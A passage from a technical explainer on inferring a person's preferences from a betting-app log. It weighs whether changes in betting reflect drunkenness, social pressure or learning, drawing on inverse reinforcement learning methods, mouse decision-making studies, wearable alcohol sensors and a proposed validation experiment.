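| The next morning, same offers | 20% | 70% |
| Same evening, the app announces that the old odds are back | 70% | 20% |
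| Same evening, a different app with the old odds | 70% | 20% |

The drunk person ignores the announcement because they never thought the odds had changed. Each choice in any of these situations provides 0.5 to 0.6 nats of evidence on average, so about six choices would favour the correct explanation by 20 to 1.

The comparison with another app depends on knowing what the person learned. Someone who concludes from a few wins that they are a skilled gambler will bet more everywhere. Drink may also have a narrower effect than the table assumes, for instance if the person bets more when drunk only because this app makes the jackpot especially noticeable.

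Cao and colleagues also prove that observing a second setting can help identify the reward. Suppose two people have different discount factors, or their actions have different effects. If their decision problems differ enough, at most one reward, up to a constant, fits both people's behaviour. A lesson changes what someone thinks their actions lead to, so in principle the theorem could apply to one person before and after the lesson, if the analyst knew what they believed at each time.

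In the betting example, the two unknowns are the values of a win and a loss. Two stretches of the log with known beliefs give two equations, and solving them gives 4 for a win and −4 for a loss. A third stretch can test these values. If the person now thinks the chance of winning is 50%, the values predict that they will accept half of the offers. If they accept 70%, no fixed pair of values fits all three stretches. But this test requires knowing the person's beliefs, and the log contains only their choices.

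### Can the shape of the change settle it?

Without such data, an analyst cannot reliably tell an episode from learning by how it begins and ends, even though drink and pressure might cause sudden changes that reverse and recur, while learning might build up slowly and last.

Learning can be as abrupt as intoxication, because a tip can change someone's beliefs between one offer and the next. Animals can also improve suddenly without being told anything. In *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning*, Bruijns, Lau and colleagues (2025) analysed 134 mice learning to turn a wheel to show whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen. Correct answers always earned water. After several sessions of poor or one-sided performance, one mouse abruptly began to respond well to patterns on both sides. Intoxication can also be gradual, because alcohol takes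 effect over several drinks.

Abruptness is also hard to measure within one evening. Suppose a person's acceptance rate jumps from 20% to 70% and stays there for 11 offers. On average, their choices favour a jump over a steady rise in log-odds across those offers by only about 1.9 nats, or odds of about six to one.

A return to normal is no more decisive, because a learner will also go back to old habits if the world goes back to its old state. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow, 2025) analysed 37 trained mice in a later stage of the same wheel task, where the world changed back repeatedly. The pattern appeared on one side in 80% of trials for a block of 20 to 100 trials, then mostly on the other side, with no signal of the change. The researchers fitted a switching model with four modes.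 In two of them the mice paid attention to the pattern, and in the other two they mostly favoured one side regardless of it. The mice tended to use left-favouring modes when the pattern was usually on the left and right-favouring modes when it was usually on the right. They could therefore have switched back and forth even if they wanted water throughout.

Some of the same mice's switches may have reflected a real change in what they wanted. The mice were more likely to enter one of the inattentive modes when they had recently received more reward. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest this may be because they had drunk enough. Switches between left and right instead followed recent choices and recent positions of the pattern. Finding this difference required examining which past events predicted each switch, not just identifying the modes. An analyst could do the same with wins, losses and bar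 payments in the betting log.

A lasting change in behaviour is a poor sign of learning because a manipulation can leave a habit behind. Someone whose flatmate urges them to bet every night for a month may carry on after the flatmate moves out. The monkeys that Ebitz and colleagues studied still behaved differently after weeks of cocaine use, even though the drug was not active during the tests. Learning can also fade, so a person who learned in March that the app's tennis odds were generous may have forgotten by May.

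Recurrence fails as a test because ordinary tastes also come and go. Someone who enjoys betting on football will bet more every autumn and less every summer, without drinking or learning anything new. Old behaviour can also return during learning. In the mouse described above, two of the modes disappeared and came back in later sessions.

This mouse's record also contains a stretch that looks very much like a manipulated episode, although it happened during ordinary training. About 330 trials into one session, the mouse suddenly began turning the wheel to the right even when the pattern was on the left. About 50 trials later it went back to responding well, and the model detected the same mode in one other session. Bruijns and colleagues suspect inattention, because the mouse had already shown that it could do the task.

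These signs can still shift the odds. Suppose nine in ten drunk episodes end by the next morning, while only three in ten changes caused by learning are reversed by then. A return to normal by morning would then triple the odds that the cause was drink rather than learning. But the analyst should not multiply the ratios for several signs together, because one innocent cause can produce several of them. For example, a promotion that starts every Friday at midnight and ends on Sunday would cause sudden rises in betting that reverse and recur.

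### Inferring a reward from someone who is still learning

Another approach is to model learning explicitly and infer the fixed reward that would explain how the person's behaviour changes. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports evidence that assuming unchanging behaviour is harmful when the person is learning. Modelling the person as a learner was usually enough for good performance, even with the wrong settings for the learning algorithm. The paper also found that a learner's behaviour can reveal differences between rewards that settled behaviour cannot. For example, a person who tries several kinds of bet before settling on one provides some evidence about how they value the others.

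#### From one improvement to a reward

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, imagine a Frenchman watching his Japanese friend learn a board game that neither of them knows. He cannot ask about the rules, but he can see how her play improves. The method assumes that a learner with policy π₁ works out the value of each action if they continued to follow π₁, then adopts the Boltzmann policy π₂ for those values. From one such improvement, an observer who knows both policies can recover the reward

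r(s,a) = (1/β) [ln π₂(a|s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) D(π₁‖π₂ at s′)],

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies in the next state. This reward may differ from the true one by terms that leave the best policy unchanged.

Jacq and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid. One policy update raised the learner's score from −19.7 to 0.72. An observer given the policies from before and after it recovered a reward that led to a score of 5.68, the best possible. They then gave the observer only 1,000 sampled steps after each update and varied how the learner learned.

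| How the learner improved | Updates observed | Learner's score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the observer assumed | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the learner in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where the learner used Q-learning, which updates its estimates from individual experiences, the observer did slightly worse on average, but results varied enough between runs that the difference may be due to chance. The observer also assumed the wrong choice consistency for the learner in every case, so the method tolerates some errors about how the learner learns.

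The method cannot handle a change of reward. In the betting app, both actions lead to the same next state, so the divergence term is the same for both and drops out. The recovered value of accepting is then the log-odds of accepting after the improvement. If someone goes from 20% to 70% because they got drunk, the calculation gives 0.85 as their permanent value and attributes their sober choices to inexperience. When they sober up, the same calculation gives −1.39. The full method fits one reward to both steps as closely as possible, so its answer would fall between the two. A poor fit would show the analyst that something is wrong, but not whether the cause was drink or a change in the odds.

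#### Learners who follow a slope

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) object that people make mistakes as they learn, so their behaviour may not improve at every step. They assume instead that the learner changes their policy in small steps, each in the direction that would raise their reward fastest. The observer then looks for the reward that best predicts the direction and size of those steps.

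In the betting app, if the person accepts with probability p and accepting is worth r more than declining, the expected reward from an offer is p × r. Each learning step changes the log-odds of acceptance by

α p(1 − p) r,

where α is the learning rate. Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 20% to 22%, which raises the log-odds by 0.12. With a learning rate of 0.5, r must be about 1.5. Ordinary IRL would infer from the 22% rate that the person dislikes betting, with a value of −1.27. The slope model infers that they like it and haven't yet found out.

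Ramponi and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered reward shrinks with more data on each version of the learner's policy. Watching more learning steps also helps, but their error bound has a term that only better data on each step can reduce. In a grid with five kinds of terrain, their method recovered the reward from four kinds of learner, three of which are also in the table. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed for a learner that followed the gradient and needed more steps for two of the others. In two simulated robot tasks, Ramponi and colleagues' method found useful rewards, though a robot trained on the recovered reward learned more slowly in one of them.

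This model restricts change more than a free reward does. A learner with a fixed r above zero can only move towards accepting more bets, apart from errors in estimating the slope. The person in the running example stops at 70% and later returns to 20%, and neither action fits a fixed reward. The analyst could reject this kind of learning, but only by assuming that the odds stayed the same.

#### What an observer can be sure of

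Both methods assume a particular way of learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can guarantee under weaker assumptions. They first consider a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero.

An observer can find the best action for such a learner in each state by predicting that the person will repeat their last choice there, but no method is guaranteed to find how much better that action is than the others. Someone who declines every bet might hate betting or might not care either way. They have no regret in either case, and the log of their choices is the same.

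They also consider a learner who follows a Boltzmann policy and whose estimate of the reward gets steadily closer to the truth. The observer can then convert the share of times the learner has chosen each action so far into a reward, as in the original betting example. If the learner's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as one over that square root.

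This guarantee depends on the person's behaviour becoming stable. The behaviour of someone who is drunk for 10% of offers, year after year, never does, but their overall acceptance rate still converges to 25%, so the method returns the same pooled value of −1.10 that ordinary IRL gave at the start. A guarantee for learners therefore does not rule out the pooling error for someone with recurring episodes.

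#### Using the outcomes as well

These methods infer a reward from behaviour without data on what the person won or lost. If the log contains outcomes, the analyst can fit a rule for how each outcome changes later choices. *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* does this for mice. After each trial, the model makes a choice more likely if it earned more than a baseline amount, and the change is larger if the choice was unlikely. The researchers estimate separate learning rates for different influences on the choice, such as patterns on the left and on the right. The model also includes gradual forgetting and random noise.

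With a learning rate of 0.5, a baseline of zero, and wins and losses coded as 1 and −1, this rule would raise a 20% acceptance rate in the betting app to 27% after a winning bet and lower it to 14% after a losing one. Drinking would not be expected to produce this pattern. The researchers compare their rule with PsyTrack, a model in which the influences on choice can drift without a learning rule. A similar comparison on the betting log would test whether wins and losses help predict when the person's behaviour changes.

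If the learning model's noise term is large, the model can fit a drunk evening as a series of random shocks, and a good overall fit would then be weak evidence of whether the person had learned anything. An analyst should check how much of each change the outcomes explain and how much the model attributes to noise.

### When learning appears as new modes

Switching models have the opposite problem, because they represent gradual learning as a switch between modes. Suppose a person's acceptance rate rises steadily from 20% to 70% over 1,000 offers as they get to know the app. A model with two fixed modes would fit acceptance rates of roughly 32% to the first half and 58% to the second, with a switch in the middle. This fit raises the log-likelihood by about 32 nats over a single fixed reward, much more than the penalty for adding one switch. A likelihood comparison would therefore strongly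 favour two modes, even though the person was only learning gradually.

Bruijns and colleagues designed their hidden Markov model to avoid this. It differs from the usual version in three ways. It has no fixed number of modes and adds one when behaviour changes sharply. The chance of leaving a mode doesn't have to be the same on every trial. And the behaviour in each mode can drift from one session to the next. Slow learning can then appear as drift within a mode, and sudden learning as a new mode.

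The mice had on average about 24 sessions and 14,800 trials each, and the researchers fitted a separate model to each mouse. The model needed eight modes to describe the behaviour of the mouse discussed earlier. In the first two, the side of the pattern had no effect on the mouse's choices, and the modes differed only in which way it tended to turn. In the third, it started to use patterns on the left and improved over several sessions, and in the sixth it performed well on both sides. Most mice went through three broad stages of understanding, though at very different speeds. New behaviour often began at the start of a session.

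The task rewarded correct turns with water throughout, so the natural explanation for most of these modes is that the mouse was learning what to do. Switching-reward IRL could still have fitted a reward to each mode. In the first mode, for instance, the fitted reward would be the same for correct and incorrect turns, which would imply that a thirsty mouse did not care about water.

The division between drift and new modes also depends on the speed of drift, which the researchers set themselves because it proved difficult to estimate from the data. A faster setting would let one mode absorb changes that a slower setting would split between two modes. The model also allows drift only between sessions, so any lasting change during a session has to appear as a switch. If each evening in the betting log counted as a session, someone who learned steadily over one evening would appear to change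 modes, just as someone who got drunk would.

*Mode* therefore means something different in work of this kind. *Cerebellar acceleration of learning in an evidence-accumulation task* follows mice through training using three modes, fitted to nearly 98,000 trials from 22 mice in an earlier study. Because the modes are fixed in advance, a mouse that learns will appear to spend more time in the better ones, which is a useful summary of its progress. In a betting log, an analyst could report the same output as more and longer drunk episodes when the person was only getting better at choosing bets.

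### How often would a comparison find the right answer?

An analyst could fit a learning model and a switching model to the same log and keep the one that predicts better. The recovery rate, or how often this picks the true process, has to come from simulations or calculations, because nobody knows which process produced the data from a real mouse or gambler. When Bruijns and colleagues argue that their model captures changes that PsyTrack and ordinary switching models miss, they are comparing descriptions of animals whose true process is unknown.

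In the best case for the betting example, the analyst knows that the person either got drunk or learned that the offers had improved, and knows the exact acceptance rates under both explanations. From the original log alone, the analyst can only guess which happened. The table shows how often the analyst would choose correctly after also seeing how the person responded to some offers from a different app on the same evening, where a drunk person accepts 70% of offers and a person who learned accepts 20%.

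| Offers seen in the other app | Correct if the person was drunk | Correct if the person had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% |
| 5 | 84% | 94% |
| 10 | 95% | 97% |
| 20 | 99% | 99% |

Ten well-chosen offers are more informative than any number of offers from the original setting. Real comparisons would do worse, because the analyst would have to estimate the acceptance rates, the learning rule and the time of the change from the same log.

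The comparison also assumes that one of the two explanations is true. Suppose the person accepts 70% of offers because they have just been paid. They will accept at the same rate in all three situations, which are the next morning, after the app announces that the old odds are back, and in the other app. The next morning's choices favour learning, while the choices in the other two situations favour drink. With ten offers in each situation, the comparison would on average favour drink by more than 300 to 1, although the person was sober throughout. The analyst could catch this mistake by checking the drink explanation against each situation separately. It predicts about two acceptances in ten offers the next morning, but the person makes about seven.

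## What do sensors, self-reports and experiments add?

A breath test would have prevented the mistake about the person who bet more because they had just been paid, by showing that they were sober. Direct measurements of drinking are usually better evidence of when someone drank than their bets are. But the measurements alone do not show that drink changed the bets, which is also required for a stretch of behaviour to count as a manipulated episode.

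### Measuring alcohol through the skin

About 1% of the alcohol a person drinks leaves through the skin, where a wristband or ankle monitor can detect it. Fairbairn, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A wearable alcohol biosensor*, tested a wristband on 100 regular drinkers. Over 14 days, each participant visited the laboratory three times, a week apart, and drank a different dose of alcohol each time. Between visits, they wore the band in daily life and took breath tests when a phone app prompted them. The laboratory sessions included cycling and contact with products such as hand sanitiser, because sweat and alcohol from outside the body can distort the sensor's readings.

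The researchers tested their algorithm only on people whose data they had not used to train it. In daily life, it detected 84% of the moments when a breath test found alcohol, and wrongly flagged 11% of sober moments. At that rate, someone who never drank and was checked six times a day would get about five false flags a week.

The band was slower than a breath test. In the laboratory and daily life combined, it detected about 70% of drinking in the first half hour after a positive breath test, and 92% over the next hour and a half. Accuracy also fell slightly the more days people wore it. The researchers replaced some bands that produced odd data, so an ordinary user might get worse results.

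"Drinking" in these figures means any alcohol. Among moments when people had been drinking, the algorithm recognised 59% of those at or above a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, and wrongly put 23% of the lower readings in the same group. If someone's betting changes only after their fifth drink, the band would be much better at showing that they had drunk something than that they had reached their fifth drink.

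Ankle monitors are bulkier but seem to fail less often. *Wearable Alcohol Monitoring Device for the Data-Driven Transcutaneous Alcohol Diffusion Model* cites malfunction rates of 2% for the SCRAM ankle monitor and 16% to 38% for a prototype of the wristband. In *The Role of Fall Rate From Transdermal Alcohol Concentration on Alcohol‐Related Consequences*, 218 people wore the ankle monitor day and night, and only 2% of the data showed signs of removal or interference. That 2% came from 24 people, so a few records can have large gaps even when the overall rate is low.

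### Detecting drunkenness from walking

Most people carry a phone that records movement, and alcohol makes people walk less steadily. For *Virtual Breathalyzer*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) recruited 30 customers at three bars. Each took a short walk before their first drink and another before leaving, with a phone in a back pocket and a band on one wrist. To detect intoxication, the algorithm compared eight seconds of movement data from each walk, and a police-grade breathalyser provided the reference readings.

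The researchers trained the algorithm on 29 people and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this until everyone had been tested. At a limit of 240 micrograms of alcohol per litre of breath, the best version identified all nine people over the limit and wrongly flagged one of the 21 under it. With so few people, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 66% and the false-alarm rate as high as 24%. Lowering the limit to 220 put one more person over it, and the same version then identified eight of ten and wrongly flagged three of 20. At a limit of 380, it missed all three people over the limit.

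Uche, Agu and colleagues (2025), in *DUI Detection From Gait Using a Multichannel 1DCNN-Attention-BiLSTM Framework*, used a larger sample of 121 people, who drank measured amounts and walked along a hospital corridor with a phone strapped to the waist. The researchers again used breath tests to establish how intoxicated people were. Their neural network, tested on people it had not been trained on, detected 92% of the drunk five-second (approximately) stretches of walking and wrongly flagged about 7% of the sober ones. It had difficulty with some intermediate alcohol levels.

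At a false-alarm rate of 7%, a sober person would set off one or two false flags a minute, because the stretches overlap and a minute of walking contains more than 20 of them. Uche and colleagues suggest acting only after three to five flags in a row. This would remove brief errors, but it would not help someone with a sore knee, whose walk stays unusual from one stretch to the next. The researchers say they have yet to separate the effects of injury, stress and tiredness from those of alcohol.

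In *Recognition of Gait Alterations Induced by Alcohol-Impairment Simulation Goggles*, participants drank nothing but walked in goggles that distort vision. A phone that recognises this change in their walk is detecting unsteadiness rather than alcohol.

Telling one drug from another may be easier. *Discriminating Between Marijuana and Alcohol Gait Impairments Using Tile CNN* (Li, Uche and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.6% accuracy in deciding from phone data whether someone had taken alcohol or marijuana. This is useful if the analyst already knows the person took one of the two, but it does not help distinguish either drug from ordinary tiredness.

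### Predicting a binge from phone data

Bae, Suffoletto and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Mobile Phone Sensors, Machine Learning, and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tried to predict binges hours before they began. They followed 75 young adults with risky drinking habits for 14 weeks, recording their location, movement, calls and phone use. Twice a week, participants reported by text message how much they had drunk the day before. The best weekend model used 12 hours of data ending three hours before drinking started. It predicted 95% of binges, and 97% of its binge predictions were correct.

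These figures probably overstate how well the model would do for a new person, or even on a new evening. Each row of data covered 15 minutes, and the researchers tested the model on a randomly chosen fifth of the rows. Rows from the same person, and possibly the same evening, could therefore be in both the training and the test data.

The choice of comparison times may also have helped the model. For days without drinking, the researchers picked a random time between 6 pm and midnight to stand in for the start of drinking. But 66 of the 122 binges started outside those hours, so time of day, the model's most informative feature, could have distinguished many of them without any information about behaviour.

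The table compares the four tests. The figures in the last column are not quite comparable, because Bae and colleagues report the share of predictions that were wrong instead of the share of sober periods wrongly flagged.

| Test | People | Source of the correct answers | Tested on new people? | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairbairn and colleagues, daily life | 100 | Breath tests | Yes | 84% of readings | 11% of sober readings |
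| Nassi and colleagues, limit of 240 | 30 | Police-grade breath tests | Yes | 9 of 9 people | 1 of 21 people |
| Uche and colleagues | 121 | Breath tests | Yes | 92% of stretches | 7% of sober stretches |
| Bae and colleagues, weekends | 75 | Self-reports | No | 95% of binge rows | 3% of binge predictions |

Testing on new people from the same study is still easier than testing on a new study. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Advance Alcohol Research* (2026) lists four studies that estimated alcohol levels from sensors, and only one of them used external data. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* (Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies that used phone sensors alone, five of them about alcohol. The typical study had 52 participants, and validation methods varied so much that the results are hard to compare.

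### What people report

Asking people whether they drank is inexpensive, and they can add details that no sensor records, such as who bought the drinks. But Thornton, Osman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measurement Properties of Smartphone Approaches to Assess Diet, Alcohol Use, and Tobacco* that people may forget, misjudge how much they drank or give the answer that makes them look best.

The review *Current approaches using remote monitoring technology in alcohol use disorder (AUD)* describes a study in which skin sensors detected alcohol in over 92% of patients over three months, while only 47% of patients reported drinking. False alarms could explain some of this gap, because a single one in three months might be enough to count a sober patient as a drinker. In another study, sensors and daily reports agreed on 79% of the data. Daily reports rely less on memory than an end-of-month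 summary does, but people still have to answer them honestly.

A diary is most useful for the parts of an evening that sensors miss. *Using Mobile Technology to Study Episodes of Alcohol Self-Administration in Daily Life* recommends combining diaries with sensors. In the betting example, a wristband could show that the person had been drinking by ten o'clock, and a diary entry could add that their friends had started a betting competition at nine.

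### Adding a sensor to the model

Suppose a sensor flags 80% of the offers the person receives while drunk and 10% of those they receive while sober. Before any evidence, the chance that they are drunk is 0.10. A flag raises it to

(0.10 × 0.80)/(0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.47.

If they then accept the bet, the odds rise by the usual factor of 3.5 and the chance becomes 0.76. The table gives all the combinations.

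| | Before the choice | After accepting | After declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Sensor raises a flag | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Sensor raises no flag | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

In the forward pass, this means adding one factor for the sensor reading o at each step:

f_t(z) = P(o_t|z) π(a_t|s_t,z) Σ f_{t−1}(y) T(y,z).

The backward pass needs the same factor. While the person is drunk, each reading supplies 1.36 nats of evidence on average, compared with 0.58 from each choice. Using both would shorten the typical detection delay from 12 offers to fewer than four.

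That estimate assumes the sensor's errors are independent, which they often aren't. If hand sanitiser sets off the wristband, the next few readings may be wrong too. Three flags at the same offer would raise the chance of drunkenness from 0.10 to 0.98 if the analyst treated them as independent. But if one splash of sanitiser could cause all three, the correct figure might be little more than 0.47. The analyst can avoid this overestimate by using one reading per half hour or by modelling how long false alarms last.

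The calculation also treats "has drunk alcohol" and "is in the drunk mode" as the same thing. Suppose the person has had a single drink at another 10% of offers, which doesn't change how they bet, and the sensor flags 80% of those offers too. A flag then raises the chance of the drunk mode only to 0.33.

#### Sensors as causes of a switch

Some evidence is better treated as a cause of the mode than as a sign of it. A payment at a bar comes before drunkenness and makes it more likely, so it can change the transition probabilities. For example, the chance that a sober person is drunk at the next offer could be

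T(sober, drunk) = 1/(1 + exp(4.6 − 2.4x)),

where x is 1 if they have paid at a bar since the last offer and 0 otherwise. This gives the usual 0.01 without a payment and 0.10 with one. If a person who was certainly sober accepts the next bet, the chance that they are now drunk is 0.28 with a payment and 0.03 without one.

The analyst should not enter the same reading in both places, because that would count it twice. The two approaches can produce different modes. When a reading changes only the transitions, the choices still determine what the modes are, and the weight of 2.4 shrinks towards zero if bar payments do not help to predict betting. When a reading is a sign of the mode, the modes are also fitted to the reading itself. Because the wristband supplies more evidence than the bets, the algorithm may divide the record by alcohol level even if alcohol has no effect on betting.

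If the fitted rewards are the same in the alcohol mode and the other mode, the analyst has found evenings when the person drank but was not in a manipulated episode. A model fitted only to choices could not have found those evenings, because the betting would not have stood out.

#### When the sensor is missing

If the battery runs out for reasons unrelated to drinking, the analyst can leave out the sensor's factor for that period. But if the person takes the band off to drink in private, the missing reading is evidence of drunkenness. Suppose the band is off for 30% of drunk offers and 10% of sober ones. A missing reading then raises the probability of drunkenness from 0.10 to 0.25.

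Bae and colleagues discarded 40% of the reported binges because of missing phone data, compared with 33% of the days without drinking. The analyst also has to know when the band is off. *Development of an alcohol biosensor non-wear algorithm* (2025) uses data from 36 people who took wristbands off and put them back on during 61 laboratory sessions. Its algorithm is meant to improve on the usual rule, which treats a low temperature as a sign that the band is off.

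### Learning from a few labelled episodes

Breath tests on a few evenings can improve the inference for the whole log. When an offer has a reliable label, the analyst sets the probability of the wrong mode to zero in both passes and leaves the rest of the fitting procedure unchanged.

The label also changes the estimates for the offers around it. In the earlier four-offer log, where the person accepted three bets and declined the last, the chance that they were drunk at the third offer was 0.61. This rises to more than 0.99 if a breath test at the fourth offer shows that they are drunk, and falls to 0.25 if it shows that they are sober. The chance stays above zero because they could have sobered up between the two offers.

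Labels name the modes as well as locating them. Without labels, swapping the two modes leaves the likelihood unchanged. Once the analyst has labelled one offer "drunk", swapping the modes would assign the sober reward to that offer, and the solution would no longer fit equally well. The name then refers to the same mode in every run of the algorithm.

One label does not ensure that the mode is related to drinking, though. If the labelled evening fell just after payday, the algorithm could still divide the log into weeks with and without money, and the weeks with money would be labelled "drunk". The analyst needs drunk and sober labels from both kinds of week. Similarly, if the person drinks only with friends, every label for drinking is also a label for company, and more labels of the same kind will not separate the effect of drinking from that of company.

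Even five labelled drunk episodes would show that the person prefers to accept when drunk. Unlabelled evenings can then make the estimated reward more precise, provided they resemble the labelled ones. The two groups may differ if the person agreed to a breath test only on quiet nights.

It is safer to treat a diary like a sensor, with its own detection and false-alarm rates, because a person may not record every evening when they drink. In the betting example, if they record only 70% of those evenings, there is still about a 3% chance that they were drunk on an evening without an entry. Labelling that evening "sober" would set the chance to zero, and no amount of reckless betting could then raise it.

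### Evidence of drinking and evidence of its effect

Kaczor, Golleru and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Ethanol Intoxication and Impairment Using Wearable Biosensors*, name intoxication and impairment as separate things to measure. Detecting a manipulated episode also requires measuring a change in what the person chose.

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Breath test | The person had alcohol in their body at that time | Whether it changed their choices |
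| Wristband or ankle monitor | When they probably drank | The exact start, the amount and any effect |
| Walking data | They were unsteady | Whether alcohol was the cause |
| Diary | What they remember and are willing to report | Episodes they forgot or concealed |
| The same choices repeated sober or alone | How their choices differ between the two conditions | Other differences between the occasions |
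| The same choices after random assignment | The average effect of the drink or the pressure | Which particular choices it changed |

Repeating the choices comes closest to the definition, because it estimates what the person would have done without the drink or the friends. If they accepted eight of 11 bets on Saturday night, the app could offer the same bets on Tuesday morning and see whether they accept about two. The analyst should not show how the first bets turned out, or the person may decline some just because they lost. Even so, they may remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent.

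Choosing the evenings by breath test, regardless of the betting, also avoids a selection error. A person who is always sober and accepts 20% of offers will accept at least six in about one of every 86 stretches of 11 offers. If the analyst searches a year's log for the wildest betting and repeats those offers, acceptances will probably fall to about two, even though the person was sober throughout.

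But people who have been drinking differ from those who haven't in other ways too. They may be celebrating, lonely or up late. To separate the effects of these differences from the effects of alcohol, a researcher has to control when the person drinks.

### How a validation study could work

A direct test of switching-reward IRL would invite adults who already drink to several evening sessions, and give each person alcohol on a randomly chosen set of evenings and a placebo on the others. Each person should be compared with themselves because the method looks for changes within one person. Fairbairn and colleagues have shown that participants will return for three sessions at different doses, so a study could add sessions with no alcohol.

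Four evenings with alcohol and four without would be a reasonable minimum. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight evenings include alcohol, so if alcohol had no effect, the chance of those four having the highest acceptance rates would be 1 in 70. With three evenings of each kind, it would be 1 in 20.

Each evening, participants would choose from a matched set of bets, including some they like when sober and some with three options, so that the researcher could check for careless choices. The researcher would pay out one randomly chosen bet at the end of the study and hide the results until then to prevent participants from learning during the experiment.

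About 12 independent offers in each condition would give a good chance of detecting a change from 20% to 70% in one person. Detecting a change from 20% to 35% would take about 135 per condition. Moods vary from night to night, so it is better to add evenings than to make more offers on each one.

#### Blinding and controls

A placebo helps to separate the effects of alcohol from those of expecting to be drunk. At higher doses, many people will notice whether their drink contained alcohol, so the researcher should ask them to guess what they drank and check whether the guesses explain the results. At any dose, the analyst who fits the modes can and should work without knowing which evenings included alcohol.

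Tiredness or a bad mood could produce behaviour similar to intoxication, so some sober sessions should take place late at night and others after participants view upsetting photographs. Frequent flags would suggest that the method is responding to tiredness in the first case and mood in the second.

| Session | Drink | What frequent flags would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | Alcohol | The method detects drinking |
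| Ordinary evening | Placebo | It has a high false-alarm rate |
| Late night after a long day | Placebo | It mistakes tiredness for drink |
| After upsetting photographs | Placebo | It mistakes low mood for drink |

A method that flagged 80% of the alcohol sessions, 10% of the ordinary placebo sessions and 60% of the late placebo sessions would be detecting a real change in behaviour, but it would be wrong to label that change "drunk" because it isn't specific to intoxication.

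#### Scoring the method

The researcher should hold out whole evenings for testing, because splitting an evening between training and testing would repeat the weakness in the study by Bae and colleagues. Tests on new evenings from people already in the training data would show how well the method works once the app has learned someone's habits, and tests on new people would show how well it works when they first sign up.

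The most useful scores would be the share of alcohol evenings detected, the detection delay and the number of false alarms per sober evening. The mode probabilities should also be accurate, so that the person is drunk for about three-quarters of the offers to which the model assigns a 0.75 chance of drunkenness. Running the test with choices alone, with a wristband alone and with both would show whether modelling the choices helps to find the episodes.

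Random assignment also provides a check on the inferred rewards. If a person accepts 20% of bets on placebo evenings and 70% on alcohol evenings, the fitted modes should reproduce that gap. These rates also imply that, of every 70 bets the person accepted while drunk, they would have declined at least 50 if sober. No experiment can show which ones, because nobody can face the same offer at the same moment both drunk and sober.

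### Social pressure has no breath test

No instrument measures social pressure as directly as a breath test measures alcohol. A phone can record who is nearby and how many messages arrive, but these data cannot be used to distinguish encouragement from friendly teasing, and they may contain no trace of a threat made in person last week.

Detecting company provides useful but limited evidence of pressure. Suppose friends are present for 20% of offers and urge the person to bet at half of those. If a phone detected the friends without error, their presence would raise the estimated probability of pressure from 0.10 to 0.50, and an accepted bet would raise it further to 0.78. Even a perfect detector of company is therefore only about as informative about pressure as the imperfect sensor in the earlier example is about drink.

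Self-reports are more useful here, but people may not notice that friends influenced them, and someone who fears a friend may not dare to report the pressure. Asking the friends separately could help, although they may remember their pressure as advice.

Without a measure of social pressure, researchers can create the pressure themselves, as Seon and colleagues did. A betting app could randomly make some bets visible to friends and keep others private, so the researcher would know when the person had an audience. The researcher could then estimate the effect of being watched by comparing the two kinds of bet.

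Participants must know about the audience, because an audience they don't know about puts no pressure on them. The researcher can still hide the study's purpose from participants and the schedule from the analyst. The pressure that matters most would be harder to reproduce. An ethics committee might allow friends to cheer for a bet, but not to threaten someone with a long walk home, and a method that detects pressure from cheering friends in a laboratory might miss pressure from a flatmate's threat.

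## Which of the inferred rewards are the person's own values?

If the validation study shows that the method labels every offer in the log correctly as sober or drunk, the analyst knows that the person acts as if accepting a bet is worth −1.39 when sober and 0.85 when drunk. For the app to set a monthly betting limit that reflects the person's values, the analyst still has to decide which figure to use. Swapping the modes' names doesn't change the likelihood, and a breath test shows only which mode goes with alcohol.

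### Why behaviour and simplicity do not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour if the observer may choose the planner freely, because the observer can always choose a planner that produces the person's behaviour whatever the reward is.

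In the betting app, the planner is the Boltzmann policy with its choice consistency. Lower consistency could not explain the earlier 70% acceptance rate when drunk, because it can only move the rate towards 50%. The rate can move past 50% if consistency can be negative, which means that the person tends to pick the option they value less.

| Explanation of the drunk choices | Value of accepting | Choice consistency | Offers accepted |
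|---|---|---|---|
| Drink changes what the person wants | 0.85 | 1 | 70% |
| Drink makes them act against what they want | −1.39 | −0.61 | 70% |
| They want nothing and accept out of habit | 0 | Not used | 70% |

More data would not help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

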